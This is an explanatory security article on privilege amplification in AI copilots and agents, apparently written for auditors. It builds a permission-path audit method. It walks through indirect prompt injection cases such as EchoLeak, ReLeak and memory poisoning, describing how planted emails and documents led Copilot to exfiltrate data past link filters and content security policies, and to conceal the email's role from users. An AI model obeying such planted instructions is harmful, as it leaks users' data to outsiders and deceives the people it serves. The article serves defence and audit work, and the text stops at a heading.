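# Privilege amplification: when low-access users steer high-access AI systems

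## How a person with little access can borrow an AI system's authority

Privilege amplification is a security failure in which a person's text or request causes an AI system to take an action that person isn't allowed to take, or disclose data they aren't allowed to see. It arises mostly in copilots and agents. A copilot is an AI assistant that is built into office software and reads the user's mail, files and meetings. An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a payment system or a code repository, in a loop until it finishes a task. Both read text from many people and then act or advise with a senior person's access.

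The terminology is not settled. Some researchers classify the problem as privilege escalation, an older term for gaining more access than an administrator intended. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) starts from the usual division into vertical escalation, which gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers, and horizontal escalation, which gives one user another user's data. NHIMG, a trade publisher on machine identities, uses "privilege amplification" more loosely, for any condition in which low-trust input can influence a high-trust action. The narrower sense suits an audit better because it specifies a person and a permission, both of which an auditor can look up.

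### Who may do what

Most of the basic terms go back at least to the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as an entity that can hold authorizations, and therefore also the unit of accountability. A permission is a particular form of access, such as reading a file as opposed to changing it. An access-control list names the principals who may use a particular file or function.

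A hypothetical company has three employees and one AI assistant. Ben is a support clerk, Dana is an engineer, and Ava is the finance director. All three are allowed to reply to customers' tickets, but only Dana is allowed to merge code, and only Ava is allowed to approve payments or send payroll data. The assistant can perform all four actions.

| Principal | Reply to tickets | Merge code | Approve payments | Send payroll data |
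|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | yes | no | no | no |
| Dana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ava | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Assistant | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In an access matrix, each column is the access-control list for one resource, and each row shows everything that one principal can do. No single cell looks wrong, but the assistant's row grants more permissions than any employee's because the company gave it everybody's permissions so that it could help everybody.

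An AI system's long list of permissions is dangerous because of how most systems check permissions. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world without keys, where a door either opens or stays shut when a person walks up to it. On Unix, for example, a program asks for a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

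The assistant's payment tool may well work the same way. A call to it contains a payee and an amount, but no record that the payment is for Ava or that the idea came from a ticket Ben wrote. The payment system finds the assistant's account on the list and pays.

### Hardy's compiler

The standard account of how this goes wrong is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It tells a "nearly true story" about events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

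Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine-runnable form) in a directory named SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff later added code that collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory, in this case the one that also held the billing records.

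A customer who had learned the name of the billing file then ran the compiler and gave that name as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, because of the license. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

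Hardy found it hard to say which line of code was at fault. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not sensibly refuse all of SYSX either, because somebody with proper access might want output there. Banning only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until somebody added the license. Similarly, an assistant that has read tickets harmlessly for a year can become unsafe when an administrator connects it to the payment system.

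Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the customer who ran it and another from its license, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program switch between the two, so a request to write the billing file on the customer's authority would fail, as it should. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the fix was hard to extend to permissions over things other than files.

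Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorize its use. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, so a customer with no access to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

A confused deputy, then, is a program with authority that someone with less authority leads into misusing it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) puts this into four conditions. Let U be the user, D the deputy, and (o, r) a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o. Then:

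1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D exercises (o, r).

The conditions fit the compiler's overwriting of the billing file. Read literally, they also fit its proper write to the statistics file, since customers presumably could not write to that file either and the write happened because a customer ran the program. The two writes differ in purpose, which Miller and colleagues include in their description of the case when they say that the compiler had legitimate access and used it for the wrong end.

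Organisations often want a junior person's request to set off an action that person couldn't take alone. Ava's company, for example, might let a ticket from Ben trigger a small refund. To tell whether an action was permitted, an auditor therefore needs a record of what each person may cause the assistant to do, as well as what each may do directly.

### Why a language model is prone to the same error

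A language model produces its output from its context, which is all the text it has received so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and the results of earlier tool calls. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's phrase about serving two masters to coding agents, where one master is the person who installed the agent and the other is whatever outside document or tool description the agent retrieved last.

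Conventional software has a good defence against confusing data with instructions. In an attack known as SQL injection, attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Developers learned to send the command and the form's contents separately, so the database engine can never interpret the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever remove the weakness completely.

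Developers tag text by source, separating the system's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools, and they train models to give these different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to predict the tag from the model's internal activations. Then they applied the classifiers to text whose style didn't match its tag. When text in the style of one open model's own reasoning was tagged as coming from the user, the classifiers gave it an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.

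The same confusion affected what agents did. The researchers gave agents a web page to summarise, with a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it worked 26% of the time. When the page also contained forged reasoning that justified the upload, success rose to between 56% and 70%. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may resist this forgery. Still, the result shows that models do treat some text as more authoritative than other text, but rely on cues that whoever writes the text can control. This corrects the claim in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), that a model treats all the text in its context as equally authoritative.

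Even perfect attention to the tags would not solve Ben's case, because a tag can mark a ticket as tool output but does not record that Ben wrote the third paragraph, that a customer wrote the fourth, or that neither may approve payments. Like the file name that Hardy's customer typed, Ben's sentence carries no permissions. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output from separate places in its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. But an agent generates a tool call from its whole context, and no line of code marks whether the call is for Ava or Ben.

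According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers also generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the damage therefore depends on how much authority the agent holds at that moment, and hardly at all on how clever the text is.

### Direct requests, injected instructions and ordinary content

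The simplest way to borrow an AI assistant's authority is to ask it for something. If Ben isn't allowed to see the payroll file but the assistant is, he can ask the assistant to send it to him, and he will get it if the tool that retrieves the file checks the assistant's account instead of his. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "confused deputy" for this case, where a logged-in user asks for data and the agent fetches it with permissions the user lacks.

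The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show how this works. When a patient asked for another patient's history by number, the assistant provided it. The testers then added a line to the developer's instructions limiting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when they sent the assistant a web page with an instruction hidden in a comment, it disclosed the other patient's records again. The leak stopped only after the assistant's tool was changed to compare the patient number with the login session and refuse a mismatch.

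That repair works because the person logged in is also the person with too little access. It doesn't help when Ava is logged in and asks the assistant to open a ticket written by Ben. Without using the assistant himself, Ben can put instructions for it in the ticket. If the assistant follows them and approves a payment, every check passes because the session is Ava's. This technique is called indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that an AI system will read so that the system follows them instead of its user's. The National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview.

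Not every instruction in a document is an attack. Siu and colleagues point out that a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants it to follow its instruction about oven temperature. They count an instruction as indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This definition correctly excludes the recipe, but it works less well in two cases.

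One strain comes from their own example of a recipe page that tells the agent which payment card to use when it orders the ingredients. They call this a violation, but their formal rule accepts any action that serves the task, and the order does, so the rule would allow it. The same problem arises in an office if Ava asks the assistant to pay an invoice and it takes the bank account number from a note Ben added. Ava wanted the payment, but Ben has chosen who receives it. The other strain is the word "unauthenticated", which fits a stranger's web page better than a colleague. Ben may be logged in and known to the company without having permission to approve payments.

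Text can also steer a model without instructing it. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight models 24 everyday organisational choices between a more and a less cautious action. Some prompts included a short account of somebody's good or bad experiences before the question. In every model, the majority choice flipped between the good account and the bad one. The largest shift, in GPT-5.6 Sol, was almost 50 percentage points.

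In a second experiment, five open-weight models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so each question had one right answer. The added reviews discussed only things like packaging and appearance. Praise for the wrong product raised its chance of selection by 19 points and criticism raised it by 17, so being mentioned apparently mattered far more than whether the review was favorable. This makes it harder to explain the earlier results as reasonable caution in response to reports of failure. In a further test on the caution choices, delivering the passages as tool output instead of user text left the original pattern in place in four models out of five.

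These tests forced a choice between two options with a single passage added, so an agent working through a hundred tickets might be swayed less. Defending against this influence is difficult because, as Zheng and colleagues note, there is no "competing instruction to reject". A filter that looks for commands will find none in a ticket where Ben complains sincerely and at length about one supplier's late invoices. The company also wants the assistant to consider such tickets, so it is hard to tell proper influence from improper.

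### An action taken, or a distorted account

All of these routes can end with the assistant acting or disclosing something on Ben's behalf. In principle, an auditor can settle such a case by looking at the table. If a payment went out because of Ben's text and Ben is not in the payments column, some check could have stopped it.

Ava can also get a distorted account and act on it herself. She asks the AI system for a summary of the week's tickets, the summary puts Ben's supplier at the top and leaves out two others, and she approves the payment with her own permission. This falls outside the strict definition of privilege amplification because Ava was allowed to approve the payment, and the log accurately names her. *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (Evron and Schneier, 2025) describes a similar problem in meetings, where people can phrase their remarks more for the AI notetaker than for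 their colleagues, and the summary later passes as impartial evidence of what happened.

Ben could do this without intending to, just by writing longer tickets than anyone else. If a company takes away its assistant's payment tool, the assistant can no longer pay anyone, but Ava still reads the same summaries.

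## Mapping who writes what the system reads and whose authority it uses

An auditor can find most of the routes from Ben's text to Ava's permissions before anyone uses them. The auditor lists who can write the text that the assistant reads, then compares those people with the ones who are allowed to perform its actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, similarly recommends tracing the path from low-trust text to a consequential action, then finding the control that limits the damage.

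### Four lists to make

The auditor first lists every source the system reads. Tickets and wiki pages are obvious sources, but an agent's harness, the software that assembles the model's context and carries out its tool calls, often adds text that nobody asked for. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined the harnesses of 12 widely used agents, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Several added file names or recent commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) to the context, usually without mention in the documentation. The researchers found these sources by analysing each harness's code, then running it to confirm what reached the model. For a closed product, an auditor can ask the vendor for a log of the complete context from a few real sessions.

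Next, the auditor lists everyone who can put text into each source. The access-control list is a starting point, but text also arrives through forms, emails and comments. The software developer Simon Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that anyone who can email a person can write to an assistant that reads that person's inbox.

In September 2025, Willison described a case that began with a public web form where potential customers leave their details. Researchers at Noma Security entered instructions in the form, and Salesforce's software stored them as an ordinary sales lead. When an employee asked Salesforce's AI agent about that lead, the agent put leads' email addresses into the web address of an image, and loading the image sent them to the researchers' server. Anyone on the internet could fill in the form, so a list of the software's users would not have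 included everyone who could write text the agent read.

The third list covers every action the system can take and everyone and everything that receives its outputs. An image server counts as a recipient, and so does Ava when she reads a summary and acts on it. OpenAI suggests working out the worst effect an agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. Approval steps help only with what comes after them, so a manager who refuses to send an email can't undo the agent's reading of a sensitive file.

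Finally, the auditor records each tool call's run-as identity, the account whose permissions the call uses. One agent can have several run-as identities. For example, it might read tickets as the logged-in user and make payments through a shared account.

### Three run-as patterns

A tool usually runs as the user who started the interaction, the person who built the agent, or a shared service account, and this choice determines who gains authority.

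| The tool runs as | Who gains authority by asking | Who gains authority by writing |
|---|---|---|
| The user who started the interaction | Nobody | Anyone whose text the agent reads gains that user's authority |
| The agent's builder | Every user gains the builder's authority | Anyone whose text the agent reads gains the builder's authority |
| A shared service account | Every user gains the account's authority | Anyone whose text the agent reads gains the account's authority |

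Salesforce's employee agents log in as the user who starts them. *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes this as the default for ServiceNow's workflow software. One Microsoft toolkit is stricter and gives an agent only the permissions that both the agent and the user hold. All of these stop Ben from getting payroll data by asking for it, but they don't stop him from steering the assistant through a ticket that Ava opens.

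Running tools as the builder is convenient during development, because the builder's account already works. In a February 2026 list of common mistakes, Microsoft warned that every user of such an agent inherits the builder's permissions. If Dana built one with her own account and shared it with the support team, Ben could merge code by asking the agent to. Administrators of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can forbid builders' credentials, but Microsoft allows them by default. Forbidding them makes tool calls fail when an agent runs on a schedule, because no user is present to sign in.

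A shared service account solves that problem and keeps working after the agent's builder leaves the company. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, gives everyone who runs an agent on a shared account the same credentials and permissions, and logs who started each run. ServiceNow offers a dedicated account for agents that need more privileges than their users have. It checks whether a person may start the agent, but according to ServiceNow, the account's roles are the same whoever starts it. An access-control list on the agent therefore limits who can start it but not what it can do. If Ava starts a run and Ben's ticket steers it, a log of who started each run will name only Ava.

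### The test for an amplifying path

With the lists complete, the auditor can test each path from a source to an action. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a system for blocking privilege escalation as it happens. The paper counts a single executed action as privilege escalation if at least one principal who influenced the action lacks permission for it at that moment.

An auditor drawing a map in advance doesn't know who will influence what, and has to ask who could. Let W(s, u) mean that principal u can write to source s, and let P(u, a) mean that u may perform action a. Then:

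s → a amplifies privilege ⇔ there is some u such that W(s, u) and not P(u, a)

A path from a source to an action amplifies privilege unless everyone who can write to the source is on the action's access-control list.

The test assumes that any text in the context can influence any action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes a similarly pessimistic view, arguing that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and that an agent's instructions are hard to trace to their origin. Newer models resist many attacks. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned and Willison reported in August 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with an automatic check on their actions. But those attempts came from 72 prepared scenarios, and a map also has to cover text that isn't an attack, like Ben's sincere complaints about a supplier.

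*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* instead compares each action with the user's request. It counts any action outside the minimal set that the request requires as escalation, regardless of who wrote the text that prompted it. This test catches some cases that the path test can't. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices can still be processed. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's permissions, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. If Ava started the agent and wrote everything it read, the path test would not flag the renewal, because she is allowed to approve payments.

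The drawback is that somebody has to work out the minimal set for every new request. The path test requires knowing only permissions and write access, which a company can look up before the assistant acts.

### Sixteen paths in Ava's company

Suppose the assistant reads four sources. Ben, Dana and Ava can all write to the tickets and the wiki. Only Dana can write code-review comments, and only Ava can write to the finance folder. Four sources and four actions make 16 paths. Each cell below names the writers who aren't allowed to perform the action. The table leaves out customers for now.

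| Source and its writers | Reply to tickets | Merge code | Approve payments | Send payroll data | Amplifying paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets (Ben, Dana, Ava) | none | Ben, Ava | Ben, Dana | Ben, Dana | 3 |
| Wiki (Ben, Dana, Ava) | none | Ben, Ava | Ben, Dana | Ben, Dana | 3 |
| Code-review comments (Dana) | none | none | Dana | Dana | 2 |
| Finance folder (Ava) | none | Ava | none | none | 1 |

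Nine of the 16 paths amplify privilege. The one from the finance folder is easy to overlook because Ava is the most senior of the three and her folder is the most restricted source. But she isn't allowed to merge code, so if a sentence in one of her documents led the assistant to merge some, she would have used Dana's authority. Whether a source is trustworthy therefore depends on the action. Dana's comments, for example, are a proper basis for a merge but not for a payment.

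The table assumes that the assistant has its own account with all four permissions. If it instead ran with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, Ben's sessions would contain no amplifying paths, because he may only reply to tickets. Dana's sessions would contain the three that end in a merge, and Ava's would contain the six that end in a payment or in payroll data. The total would still be nine, or eight if Dana's account couldn't read the finance folder. But Ben could no longer start these actions himself and would have to wait until Ava or Dana asked the assistant to read something he wrote.

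### Two quicker screens

A company with hundreds of sources may want a faster check than the full table. It can check each system for Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A system with all three can read private data and send it to an attacker. The assistant in Ava's company has all three, since it can reach payroll data, reads customers' tickets, and replies to those customers.

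This screen reveals a possible leak that the table does not show. The table shows no problem with the path from tickets to replies because all three employees may reply to tickets, but a reply could contain payroll figures. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that their own rule has the same limit, since permission to perform an action does not make its recipient or contents safe. An auditor should count a reply that contains payroll data as sending payroll data, and test it under that column.

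However, the trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison concedes in *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of blog posts. It catches at most three of the nine amplifying paths, the ones that end in sending payroll data. If the company blocked every outgoing message, the assistant would pass the screen, but three paths to a merge and three to a payment would stay open.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the screen. It lists three properties:

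- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Changing state includes merging code and approving payments, so this rule can catch all three kinds of harmful action in the example.

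Willison welcomed the change but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled any pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter much, for example in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading of B, the payment system counts even if the assistant sees nothing confidential in it.

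The rule still requires a single decision about whether each input is trustworthy, and the diagram describes the danger as coming from "externally authored data". In Ava's company, that would apply to the tickets, where customers write. A session that reads only the wiki, the code-review comments and the finance folder would then have just B and C, and could run unsupervised with six amplifying paths open. Classing the wiki as untrustworthy too would leave three:

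- from Dana's comments to payments
- from Dana's comments to payroll data
- from Ava's folder to merging code

Classing all four sources as untrustworthy would put every session under supervision, including work on the seven paths that don't amplify privilege. No way of dividing the sources into two groups picks out exactly the nine paths that do, because Dana and Ava are each trusted for different actions. Meta's hypothetical example of an internal coding agent comes closer, because it filters everything it reads by author. But the filter would also have to account for which action the text might influence.

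Neither Meta's rule nor the table covers the distorted summary that leads Ava to approve a payment herself. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious outcomes that its rule does not address. But a map that records who reads each output at least shows that Ben's tickets reach Ava.

### How a map goes wrong

The first omission to fix is that the ticket row leaves out customers. Customers aren't authorized to reply on the company's behalf, so adding them means the path from tickets to replies also amplifies privilege, which raises the number of amplifying paths from nine to ten. The company can't sensibly close this path, because a useful reply depends on what the customer wrote. It can decide to let customers cause replies, record that decision, and restrict what a reply may contain.

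People can influence what a system reads without writing any of it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker-controlled gateway that forwards a harmless message from one trusted person and suppresses a conflicting message from another. Every word that reaches the model has a trusted author, but the attacker has influenced the result by choosing which message gets through. They conclude that records must list such a relay as an author. The same reasoning applies to anyone who can adjust a mail filter or the ranking of search results that the assistant reads.

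The map can change when someone joins a group, even if nobody edits the folder's permissions. Suppose the finance folder's access-control list includes a group called Finance, which contains a smaller group for temporary staff. If Ben joins the temporary staff to help with the year-end accounts, he inherits permission to write to the folder. Ben isn't allowed to approve payments or send payroll data, so the folder now has three amplifying paths instead of one. An auditor who writes only "Finance" on the map will miss this, so the map needs to list each group's current members. It also needs to list the members of any group that can start an agent. Microsoft's list of mistakes includes sharing agents with broad groups or the entire organisation.

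Copying text hides who wrote it. If Ava pastes a paragraph from Ben's ticket into a document in the finance folder, the file's history will probably name only her, and the path from that folder to payments won't show Ben's influence. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this laundering. To prevent it, they require a document's recorded authors to include everyone recorded as an author of its sources. If A(d) is the set of recorded authors of document d, then A(d′) ⊆ A(d) for every source d′ of d. Most file histories don't meet this requirement because they record only who saved a file.

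Assistants copy text too. In tests by Li and colleagues, instructions in a tool's output led agents to save text in memory files, which the agents loaded again in later sessions. Some of those files entered the context with a higher priority than the tool output. So if an assistant can save notes to a source, everyone whose text it reads is an indirect writer of that source. Saved notes also weaken one way of satisfying Meta's rule, which is to start a new session with a fresh context, because notes loaded from the old session can carry Ben's text into the new one.

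Companies also keep adding agents and tools after an audit. Each new action adds one path for each source, so letting the assistant change suppliers' bank details would add four. Microsoft describes a support employee who builds a help desk agent, connects it to an internal database, and turns off authentication because only colleagues are supposed to use it. Security teams rarely get an alert when this happens. Microsoft also lists tool connections copied from one agent to another, published agents that nobody has used for a month but that anyone with access can still call, and agents whose owners have left the company.

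OpenAI recommends deciding in advance which changes will trigger a new review. For this kind of map, the triggers should include a new source, a new tool, a different run-as account and a change in a group's membership. These triggers won't reveal an agent that was never on the map, so the auditor also has to search the company's systems for agents regularly.

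## Checking office copilots and the summaries they give executives

More people can probably put text in front of an office copilot than in front of any other system on the map, because it reads email, including email from strangers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, runs with the permissions of the person using it, so the main risk comes from the people whose text it reads.

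### How a copilot finds its material

Microsoft's software indexes an organisation's content before anyone asks a question. Besides keywords, it uses what Microsoft calls a semantic index, which represents text as vectors (long lists of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, so a search for an email praising a vendor can find one that uses the word "elated". One index covers text files on the organisation's SharePoint sites, where employees share documents, and another covers a single user's mailbox and working documents. The software adds new files from shared sites daily and picks up edits to indexed files immediately. If Ben rewrites a paragraph in an old shared document, the answer to Ava's next question can draw on the new wording.

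When Ava asks something, Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft's programs to an organisation's data. Microsoft lists calendar events, emails, chats, documents and meetings among Copilot's sources, and Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture* adds transcripts of Teams meetings. The ranking of the results depends on keywords, closeness in meaning, and signals about Ava and the people she works with.

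The search leaves out anything Ava's account isn't allowed to open. Copilot adds the remaining passages to her question and sends both to a language model. Copilot then queries Graph again and shows her the reply.

The selection step can be written roughly as follows, where v is the reader, q is the question, and R(v, d) means that v may open document d:

C(v, q) = the k highest-ranked documents d for q such that R(v, d)

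### What the permission check leaves out

The condition R(v, d) depends on the reader and the document, but not on the document's author. It protects confidentiality (who may learn data) but not integrity (who may influence data or an action). Ben isn't allowed to approve payments, but his ticket can enter the context for Ava's question about payments as long as she is allowed to open it.

An author can also satisfy the condition alone, by emailing Ava or sharing a document with her. Either action gives her access to the content, so the person who wants to influence her assistant grants the permission that the software then checks.

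The check also removes less for more senior readers. Ben can open few files, so Copilot leaves a lot out of his results. Ava can open far more, so her assistant draws on text from more people in the same sessions where it can reach the most sensitive data.

Microsoft gives administrators some control over what Copilot finds. They can attach sensitivity labels to files or exclude a SharePoint site from the organisation-wide index, which Microsoft suggests only for sensitive material such as payroll. Both measures are based on how secret a document is, so an administrator following this advice would have no reason to exclude a ticket that anyone can write and everyone can read.

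### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security worked out how an outsider could take data from an organisation through Copilot by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports but does not reproduce it. The outsider needed no account at the organisation and no access to Copilot. The email contained only text, so it had no malicious attachment for a mail filter to find.

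The email had no effect until its recipient asked Copilot a work question that led it to retrieve the message. Copilot could also read the recipient's other mail and every file that person could open, so the possible loss depended on who received the email. The email contained instructions for Copilot to find the most sensitive details available and put them into a web address belonging to the attacker.

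Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the attack got past each of them:

1. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text. The email passed because it read like a business request to its human recipient. It also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the recipient would see no sign of where the answer had gone wrong.
2. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed an alternative notation that puts the address at the end of the text. At this point the recipient would still have had to click.
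3. The attack therefore used an image, because the chat window loads images automatically. The browser would normally have refused, since a content security policy (a list of sites from which a page may load material) excluded the attacker's server.
4. The list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses to preview them. The image's address pointed to that service, which passed the request and the stolen data on to the attacker.

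The permission check worked correctly. Copilot could read the email and the internal files because the recipient had permission to read them. The sender did not have permission to read the internal files, but the check does not cover the sender.

Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said in the advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw and users didn't need to do anything.

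EchoLeak advanced on earlier attacks by starting from an unsolicited email and needing no click. Reddy and Gujral overstate its novelty when they call it the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The recipient had to click that link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July. Attacks that use images to carry data out go back at least to one on Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023.

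ConfusedPilot, a 2024 project by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that text planted in one document among a company's files could corrupt the answers Copilot gave to other employees. Such an attack needs no outgoing link, because the harm comes from the false answer.

### ReLeak and other cases from 2026

Some of the same researchers returned to Copilot after Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim Security. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more ways to take data from Copilot without the user clicking anything. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that all three began like EchoLeak, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved when the recipient asked an ordinary question. The three attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

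| What Copilot produced | How the data left | Identifier | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image address containing the data | Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| An Office or PDF file containing a link | Microsoft's background processing accessed the file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Python code, which Copilot ran | The code contacted an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

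Microsoft rated the third flaw critical, at 8.6. Copilot runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the documented block on outgoing traffic failed. Microsoft says in its advisory that customers don't need to take any action, and Cato knows of no exploitation. Two of the three identifiers still had no full public record when Faisal wrote.

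Microsoft had closed the route EchoLeak used to get data out in 2025, but an outsider's email could still enter Copilot's context and steer the model. Copilot could by then create files and run code, and each ability gave the data another way out. In EchoLeak and two of the ReLeak attacks, a Microsoft service made the final request to the attacker's server. A list of trusted sites is therefore weak protection if one of them will fetch any address it receives.

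Insiders are a concern too. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account, describes several attacks on Copilot. In one, someone shares a Word document with the victim. When the victim typed a greeting to Copilot in that document, the assistant searched the victim's mail for a particular message and put its contents into the web address of a font, which the program then loaded. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24299, in March 2026. Ben shares Word documents every week, and Ava has more reason to open one from him than from a stranger.

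The researcher also used a document to change Copilot's long-term memory, which Copilot applies to later conversations. In one demonstration, the victim uploaded a biography of Einstein and asked for a summary, and Copilot ended the summary by asking whether the information was helpful. Whether the victim answered yes or no, Copilot stored an instruction from the document and from then on sent any password the victim mentioned to an outside server. Deleting the document would not have removed the stored instruction. Microsoft reported this fixed in December 2025. But memory was on by default, and according to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, changes to it left no entries in the audit log.

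A link can also give an attacker access. In June 2026, Microsoft assigned an identifier to SearchLeak, a flaw that could expose mail, calendar entries and files after one click on a crafted microsoft.com link. The Next Web notes that filters for suspicious links were unlikely to stop it because the domain was genuine.

### When the summary itself is the problem

*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, from the security company Permiso, describes a case that falls between data theft and a merely slanted summary. Permiso's researchers added text to an ordinary email, and Copilot's summary of it then included a false security alert with a link to click. In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their contents into the link. Permiso reports that another group had produced similar false alerts in Google's Gemini for Workspace.

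Copilot's behaviour depended on where the researchers used it. The summary button in Outlook sometimes refused and sometimes showed traces of the planted text. Outlook's chat pane was usually more cautious, and Copilot in Teams complied most readily. A short, obvious instruction triggered a refusal, but the same idea in a longer, more natural email worked in some places. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw, CVE-2026-26133, on 11 March 2026.

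Microsoft classed the flaw as information disclosure in the record it filed, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) reproduces. That fits the Teams messages in the link. The false alert on its own disclosed nothing, though it could have led a reader to do something harmful. The classification also wouldn't have fitted if the planted text had only moved one supplier to the top of Ava's summary.

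People can distort a summary without hiding any text. Evron and Schneier expect some meeting attendees to adapt what they say to an AI notetaker. These attendees label a point as the key takeaway, repeat it, and contrast it with an alternative so that the matter sounds settled. It also helps to speak early or when the discussion changes subject. The notetaker often has to fill in sections such as "Action Items", so a sentence that sounds like an action item is more likely to be included. Models also tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a transcript than to the middle.

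Suppose Ben says at the start and end of a meeting that the supplier was the main cause of the late orders. In between, Dana explains at length, with several qualifications, that a software fault probably held up half of them. The summary could name the supplier as the cause even though nobody has tampered with anything, the transcript is accurate, and Ben may believe what he said.

Evron and Schneier cite research on which parts of a text models favour, but they don't measure how far a speaker can shift the summary of a real meeting. The product experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to measuring this effect, though picking one product from a list is a simpler task than summarising a week's tickets. Both praise and criticism made the models more likely to choose the wrong product. If mention matters more than tone, a ticket Dana writes to defend the supplier could have the awkward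 effect of making the supplier more prominent in Ava's summary.

Some of the countermeasures that Evron and Schneier list could also distort summaries. Giving repeated content less weight would make Ben's tactic less effective, but it would also discount a fault that ten customers had reported separately. Weighting statements by the speaker's role would favour managers, even when a junior engineer is the only person in the room who knows what broke. Favouring consensus would discount one person's warning even when it is correct.

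### Is this just lobbying?

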